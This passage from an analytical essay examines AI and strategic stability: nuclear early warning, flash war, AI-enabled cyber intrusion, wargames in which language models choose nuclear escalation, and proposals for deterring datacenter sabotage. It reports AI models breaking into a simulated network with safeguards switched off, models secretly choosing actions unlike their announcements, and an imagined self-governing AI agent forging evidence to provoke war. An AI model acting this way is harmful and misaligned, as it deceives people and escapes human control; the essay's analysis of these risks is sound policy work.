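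f′(R) = P₂h(1 − B) ÷ {(1 − P₂)[1 − h(1 − R₂)] − P₂h(1 − R)}.

The left side is the extra false-alarm risk that comes with slightly better detection, and the right side is how much of that risk the government should accept. The right side rises with P₂, so a government has reason to accept more false-alarm risk when its rival is jumpier.

Suppose each side raises its false-alarm risk by half of any increase it sees in the other's. If one side's risk rises by one percentage point, the other adds half a point, the first adds another quarter, and so on. The steps shrink, and the total increases settle at about 1.3 points for the first side and 0.7 for the second. If each side responds with nine-tenths of the other's increase, the totals are about 5.3 and 4.7 points. If each matches the other's increase, the totals keep growing.

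Schelling noted an exception. If the rival's detection also improves a lot, attacking it by mistake becomes more dangerous for the first side, because the attack is less likely to catch the rival by surprise. That may persuade the first side to be more careful.

He also warned that better warning equipment is not always stabilising. As an illustration, suppose the false-alarm risk is B = cR², where R is the chance of detecting a real attack, and a government raises detection as long as each extra percentage point adds no more than 0.1 points of false-alarm risk. With c at 0.1, it sets detection at 50 percent and has a false-alarm risk of 2.5 percent. New software then lowers c to 0.0625, which would cut the risk to about 1.6 percent if detection stayed the same. But extra detection now adds less risk, so the government raises detection to 80 percent, and its false-alarm risk rises to 4 percent.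 Its rival has less hope of a successful surprise attack but more reason to fear being attacked by mistake.

Both sides would be better off if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. If the sides are identical and prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, the best deal in the model is to have no warning systems at all. Schelling recognised one obstacle to such a deal, which is that real governments have other enemies to watch for. Governments also could not check that a rival was keeping to an agreed setting, because the setting depends partly on how long commanders will wait to be sure.

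### Does AI buy time or take it away?

AI can shorten the steps before the president's decision, although it cannot slow a missile. If it cut the operators' time from eight minutes to three, the president could have 15 minutes to decide instead of ten. This is the strongest argument that AI gives the president more time, and it is reasonable as long as the president gets the minutes saved.

The time that AI saves may not go to the leaders who have to decide, however. A government with faster warning might adopt a launch-under-attack plan that it would previously have considered unworkable. Its rival might respond by moving missiles closer, which would shorten the warning time again. Agahi reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which greatly reduced the time that targeting took. If commanders use the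 time saved to strike sooner, they gain no extra time to think. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

Secure forces are a more dependable way to gain time. A president with submarines safely at sea can risk losing the silos and let the 30-minute deadline pass while officers check a doubtful warning. Better tracking of submarines and mobile launchers would therefore make every weakness in the warning system more dangerous.

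### Flash war and entanglement

A flash war is an escalation in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent and most of the way back up in just over half an hour.

Suppose a ship's automated defences jam an approaching drone, and the drone is programmed to fire at the source of any jamming. The ship's system then attacks the drone's base. If each reaction takes two seconds, the two sides could take thirty such steps in a minute, before any officer had understood the first. Nobody can halt both sides of a battle the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

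No flash war has happened yet. As long as humans control nuclear launches, one would probably begin with drones or cyberattacks. Leaders might then discover a battle already under way without knowing who started it, which could lead each side to think a nuclear attack is more likely.

Entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases, would make this confusion worse because an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. An enemy might disable them to win a conventional battle, but the United States would also lose part of its ability to see a nuclear strike coming.

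Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites the May 2025 conflict, in which Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. One target, Nur Khan air base, is close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The fighting ended within days without either side using nuclear weapons, but a more frightened government might have seen the strike on Nur Khan as an attempt to disable its arsenal.

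A cyber intrusion is even harder to interpret, because the intruder can use the same access for spying or sabotage. That access may also tempt the intruder to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a wargame study by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some groups of players could hack the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

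AI is making intrusions easier. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network this British government body had built. They succeeded in every completed run, without human help or a planted way in, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. However, the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

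A nuclear command network should be much harder to enter, because trained staff watch it and parts of it are not connected to the internet. But the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant showed that isolated networks can still be breached. An intrusion that takes five hours is too slow to matter once missiles are in the air. The danger comes earlier in a crisis, when one side finds an intruder in a network its nuclear forces use and has to guess the intruder's purpose.

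A state may also have to guess who the intruder is. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, imagines an AI agent that pays for its own computing and takes orders from no government. The agent might fake a message between two nuclear powers, or pose as a trusted online analyst and publish false evidence that one of them had moved its warheads. The other might then conclude that it would have less warning of an attack. The scenario is speculative, but the idea of a third party provoking a war between two others is old, and Schelling mentions it in a footnote to his chapter on warning systems.

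### Simulated crises and automated threats

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random rule sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents.

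Models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it. No model made a concession, even when it was losing, whereas both Kennedy and Khrushchev made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This is the most relevant finding because a deadline after which defeat is final is much like the moment when a vulnerable force is about to be lost. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other features. The games also had winners, and some instructions included a warning that the player's opportunity might not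 come again. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a model that has shown restraint only without time pressure.

Schwartz and Horowitz studied another danger, that a state might automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to respond with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin would decide whether to carry out an explicit nuclear threat. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected such a response.

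In a survey of 800 members of the British public, automating the threat raised respondents' estimates of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, and raised the share strongly opposed to defying the threat from 11 to 20 percent. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, used less dramatic wording. Respondents again found the automated threat more believable, but the survey showed no clear effect on their willingness to defy it.

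The 117 members of Parliament in the third experiment showed the opposite pattern. They thought nuclear use about equally likely in both versions, at roughly 39 percent, but were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) later wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but only the first survey clearly found both effects.

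The surveys therefore give some evidence that a state that wants to intimidate others could be tempted to automate. But the respondents were deciding whether to defy a threat, not whether to fire first, and they were in no danger. Neither their answers nor Payne's models can show what a real leader would do with ten minutes to respond to a doubtful warning.

### Which remedies would relieve the pressure?

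In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. If both countries honour the statement, it removes the danger that a machine will launch on its own, but it doesn't give leaders more time or better advice. Compliance is also very hard to verify, because engineers could change the software the day after an inspection. Perry World House notes that governments have not yet formally committed to renounce AI launch decisions.

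Two years later, Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement appears in no written statement, and according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how it would work. Such a rule could reduce the risk of flash war, but the word "major" leaves a gap because a flash war could begin with minor actions.

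In fail-safe reviews, independent experts regularly examine a country's nuclear systems for anything that could cause an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch. A country can hold these reviews without a rival's consent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants them to cover AI as well, which could reduce false alarms and excessive reliance on AI advice. A rival could not check the findings, because publishing them would reveal weaknesses. It would still have less to fear if the reviewed country had fewer false alarms, provided that country did not respond by making its warning system more sensitive.

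Hotlines help leaders avoid misreading an accident or a cyber intrusion, because one can explain to the other what happened. Both sides can test the line, but neither can verify what the other says on it or be sure that the other will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

Limits on basing weapons near an enemy's launchers or capital would give leaders more time to decide. Keeping missiles 30 minutes' flight away instead of 10 adds 20 minutes, far more than AI could save even if it did all the operators' work instantly. Schelling discussed such limits because missiles of the 1950s became less accurate with distance. Accuracy now depends much less on range, so flight time is the better argument for these limits.

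These limits are also the easiest to verify, at least on land, where satellites and inspectors can look for launchers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and provided for inspections, but it collapsed in 2019. Similar checks would not work for submarines, which can approach a coast unseen. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House sees more promise in agreements about AI in nuclear systems, although many of those would be harder to verify than a ban on missile bases.

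## Do vulnerable datacenters create the same pressure to act first?

Since 2025, analysts have applied similar reasoning to datacenters, which house the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. If a country expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless, it has a motive to damage the rival's datacenters before that happens. Knowing this, the rival has a motive to finish developing its AI sooner or to strike first.

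### The MAIM proposal

The best-known version came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that the great powers already live under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the effort.

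The dominance they had in mind would come from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. If only one state had it, that state might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. In their view, the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all the research that produces better AI systems. A lead of a few months could then grow too large to close. Rivals would have reason to fear the leader whether it kept control of the resulting system or lost it.

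Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on datacenters. The three authors wanted to make this threat more predictable. States would agree on an escalation ladder, so that each knew what response to expect. They would build datacenters far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help them tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

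MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to sabotage an AI project before anyone has used it to do harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this preemption, although it is closer to prevention when the feared attack is still years away. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a disarming first strike, whereas MAIM works only if each side's AI projects stay vulnerable to one.

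### Would the threat of sabotage work?

To sabotage the right project at the right time, a government has to know how far its rival has got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could know this about each other. Spies can count chips and watch construction sites, but that wouldn't reveal a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors. A government could also see a threat where there is none. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence.

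Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. They are right that governments would spy and worry anyway, but a government that has already prepared its sabotage and said what would provoke it can act more quickly on a mistaken assessment.

It is also unclear what should count as provocation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a clear enough red line. Another critic, David Abecassis, had warned that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.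 They add that deterrence can work without precise lines, since no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though nobody knows exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. This comparison is weak in one respect, because a company could hand the last tenth of its research to AI without any outsider noticing, while a national blackout would be obvious to everyone.

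Even successful sabotage may only delay an AI project, because the owner can rebuild the datacenter or move the training elsewhere. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller objected in March 2025 that a state that halts its program under threat loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the program, so it might as well continue and hope the rival doesn't attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence, since it can steer developers away from the riskiest methods and force them to spend money on protection.

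A hypothetical example shows when this reply works. Suppose a program is worth 60 without automated research and 100 with it, but automating the research brings a 50 percent chance of losing everything to sabotage. The automated program is worth 50 on average, so the owner does better not to automate. But if the rival demands that the whole program stop, complying would leave the owner with nothing, so the owner carries on. The threat is therefore more likely to work against one dangerous practice than against AI development in general, provided that the rival can see whether the practice has stopped.

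The threat could also make the race faster or more secretive. Mazarr argues that a side which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might respond to MAIM by hardening its datacenters, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja think that hiding would be difficult, because the largest datacenters give off so much heat that they cannot easily go underground. They also think that protecting datacenters would slow the owner down, and that if a state hardened its projects anyway and refused to negotiate, rivals would have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions".

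This last step is dangerous because a state that only wants to protect itself would also harden its datacenters, as Mazarr recommends the United States do. Under MAIM, its rivals might treat this precaution as a reason to attack.

### Acting before the window closes

A vulnerable datacenter may tempt a rival most when it is about to become less vulnerable. Let L be the loss a government would suffer if its rival achieved dominance, r the chance that the rival is really on course to do so, q the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking now is better than never attacking if

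qrL > C.

Suppose L is 100, C is 10, r is 0.2 and q is 0.6. An attack then has an expected benefit of 12 and a net gain of 2. Suppose also that the government could wait a year and learn whether the danger is real. If q falls only to 0.3 in that time, waiting is better. There is a 20 percent chance that the government will need to attack, and the attack would then have an expected net gain of 20, so waiting is worth 4 on average. But if q falls to 0.1, an attack next year would gain nothing, so the government does better to attack now, even though there is an 80 percent chance that the danger isn't real.

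Governments have sometimes acted this way. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of Japan, whose leaders began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might plausibly feel the same desperation. In the United States, the analyst Jacob Stokes has written that if China came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks, Washington should consider extreme actions, including preventive strikes on Chinese datacenters.

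The result depends heavily on C, though. In the example, raising C from 10 to 13 makes an attack now a losing choice, and C could be far higher than 13 for an attack on a nuclear-armed country. China may also not believe that its chance to act is running out. Mueller notes that it might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy their work and apply it more effectively, in which case sabotage would be self-defeating. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

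Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war over AGI unlikely. They think a state with AGI would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a state without AGI would be to attack the leader. This is plausible because the leader would have better weapons and might expect to suffer less for using them. MAIM is mainly about the opposite case, in which the laggard attacks.

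### The "suicide region"

The pressure to act first may also lead states to rush their own AI instead of attacking a rival's. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, compares this choice with a nuclear first strike. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance of success, D the damage from war if the strike fails and I the cost of acting. A nuclear first strike pays only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π.

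If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify an attack with a 50 percent chance of success, but only about 12 if the chance is 90 percent. Fear of retaliation deters an attack less as the enemy's forces become easier to destroy.

In Tan's AI race, acting means deploying AGI. Now π is the chance that the system does what its makers intend, and D is the damage from a global catastrophe if it does not. A state that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. Tan assumes that if it waits, its rival will deploy instead with the same chance of catastrophe, so waiting brings −(1 − π)D. The expected damage is the same either way and cancels out. Deploying is then better than following whenever

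V > I ÷ π.

At a 50 percent chance of success, the threshold is 2 instead of 102. Tan calls the gap between these two values the suicide region. If the prize is worth 50, for example, the state that deploys first can expect −26 and the state that follows −50. Each would rather deploy first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 60 percent and its rival's at 50 percent. By deploying first, it reduces the expected damage from 50 to 40 and gives up only 1, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

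The brake fails because Tan assumes that someone will deploy. If both states wait, there is no catastrophe and each gets 0, which is much better than −26. In this example, a state that can be sure of deploying first should do so only if it thinks its rival is more than 52 percent likely to deploy otherwise. This is close to Schelling's game, in which two states can hold back safely as long as each thinks the other is unlikely to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

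Inspections could help by showing each side that the other is waiting. Tan agrees they would help while both sides are far from AGI, but warns they could backfire once AGI is close. A lagging state that learned its rival was about to reach it might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Does the winner take everything?

Tan also assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing. If the loser could expect a share S of the prize, the threshold for deploying would rise to I ÷ [π(1 − 2S)]. With the earlier numbers, a quarter share raises the threshold only from 2 to 4, and eliminating the suicide region would take a share of about 49.5 percent. A modest share for the loser therefore does little to slow deployment in this model. Doubts about whether the winner takes everything matter more for preventive attack, because they reduce both the size and the likelihood of the loss that an attacker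 hopes to avoid.

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives good reasons for such doubts. He argues that AGI would not free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation, because decoys, mobile launchers and the lack of rehearsal would still make a disarming strike too uncertain. Perfect missile defence would be even harder, since an enemy could use missiles that change course or smuggle bombs in by sea. If Fearon is right, a state that lost the AI race might become relatively poorer and weaker but could still deter an invasion.

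An economic or scientific lead may not be permanent, either. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and thought it could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that a state would have to apply AGI to gain wealth, power or influence from it. In July 2026, RAND described plausible scenarios in which a country that loses the race to advanced AI pulls ahead later because it copes better with the accidents and disruption that follow.

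Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the US and China may be only months apart, but argue that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. They say no state can base its security on the hope that this won't happen. That is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that sabotage would be worth the risk of war. Even if Fearon is right, a state's belief that its rival is about to gain such an advantage could be dangerous, as with missile tracking.

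### Is a datacenter like a missile?

Datacenters are exposed to attack. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes show that a country much weaker than the United States can hit an American company's datacenters, at least when they are just across the Gulf. But the strikes are poor evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's training run, because Iran was attacking cloud infrastructure in a war that had already begun.

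But an exposed datacenter differs from an exposed missile in several ways.

| | Missile in a silo | AI datacenter |
|---|---|---|
| **Using it early** | Launching before enemy warheads land | Rushing training or deployment, or attacking the rival first |
| **What survives its loss** | Missiles based elsewhere | Other datacenters and any copies of the model stored elsewhere |
| **Replacing it** | Too slow to matter in a nuclear war | Quick if other datacenters have room, slow if chips are scarce |
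| **Retaliating after its loss** | Only with surviving forces | With nearly all military and cyber forces |

The biggest difference between attacking missiles and attacking datacenters is in retaliation. A state that destroys its enemy's missiles protects itself, because those missiles can no longer be fired at it. Destroying a datacenter leaves the owner's missiles and hackers in place, so the owner can still retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which could deter China from sabotaging an American project.

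This weakens one of the main arguments for a spiral of fear. AI Frontiers describes each side expecting to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and concluding that it must attack first. But bombing the rival's datacenters would not stop the rival from bombing back. Datacenters would be more like missiles if they were running AI that carried out cyberattacks, as the best models increasingly can. Even then, the owner could run copies of that AI elsewhere.

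Retaliation is a weaker deterrent against small or secret attacks. Mueller points out that a victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. A threat to respond in kind may also fail, because a state that is far behind might gladly lose its own AI program if its rival lost one too. To make a stronger response more believable, a state could put its datacenters near cities, where an attack would be more likely to escalate. That would put many more civilians in danger, and "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends building datacenters away from cities.

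The owner of a datacenter is also under less time pressure than a president with missiles in silos. A trained model is a set of files, called weights, that the owner can copy and store in several places. Developers also save copies during training, so an attack need not destroy months of work if a recent copy is somewhere safe. The owner would still need enough chips to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, which might delay a project far longer than the loss of one building. An attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets to cripple the whole American or Chinese AI industry by force, and Mazarr and colleagues thought neither country could do that without nuclear weapons.

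The remaining pressure is mainly to hurry. An owner that expects sabotage next year has a reason to finish training this year, perhaps by cutting safety tests. Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners in this way. Sabotage could add to that pressure even if no state launches an armed attack, and a rushed system could harm its owner as well as its rivals.

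During the Cold War, the usual answer to a vulnerable force was to make it harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose the same for AI, so that an attack would achieve too little to be worth making. Mazarr would combine this with mutual pledges not to attack each other's AI projects and with better intelligence on their progress. Resilience would give the owner less reason to hurry and the rival less hope of a successful attack. MAIM's proponents would stress that it would also make a dangerous system harder for other states to shut down if its owner lost control of it.
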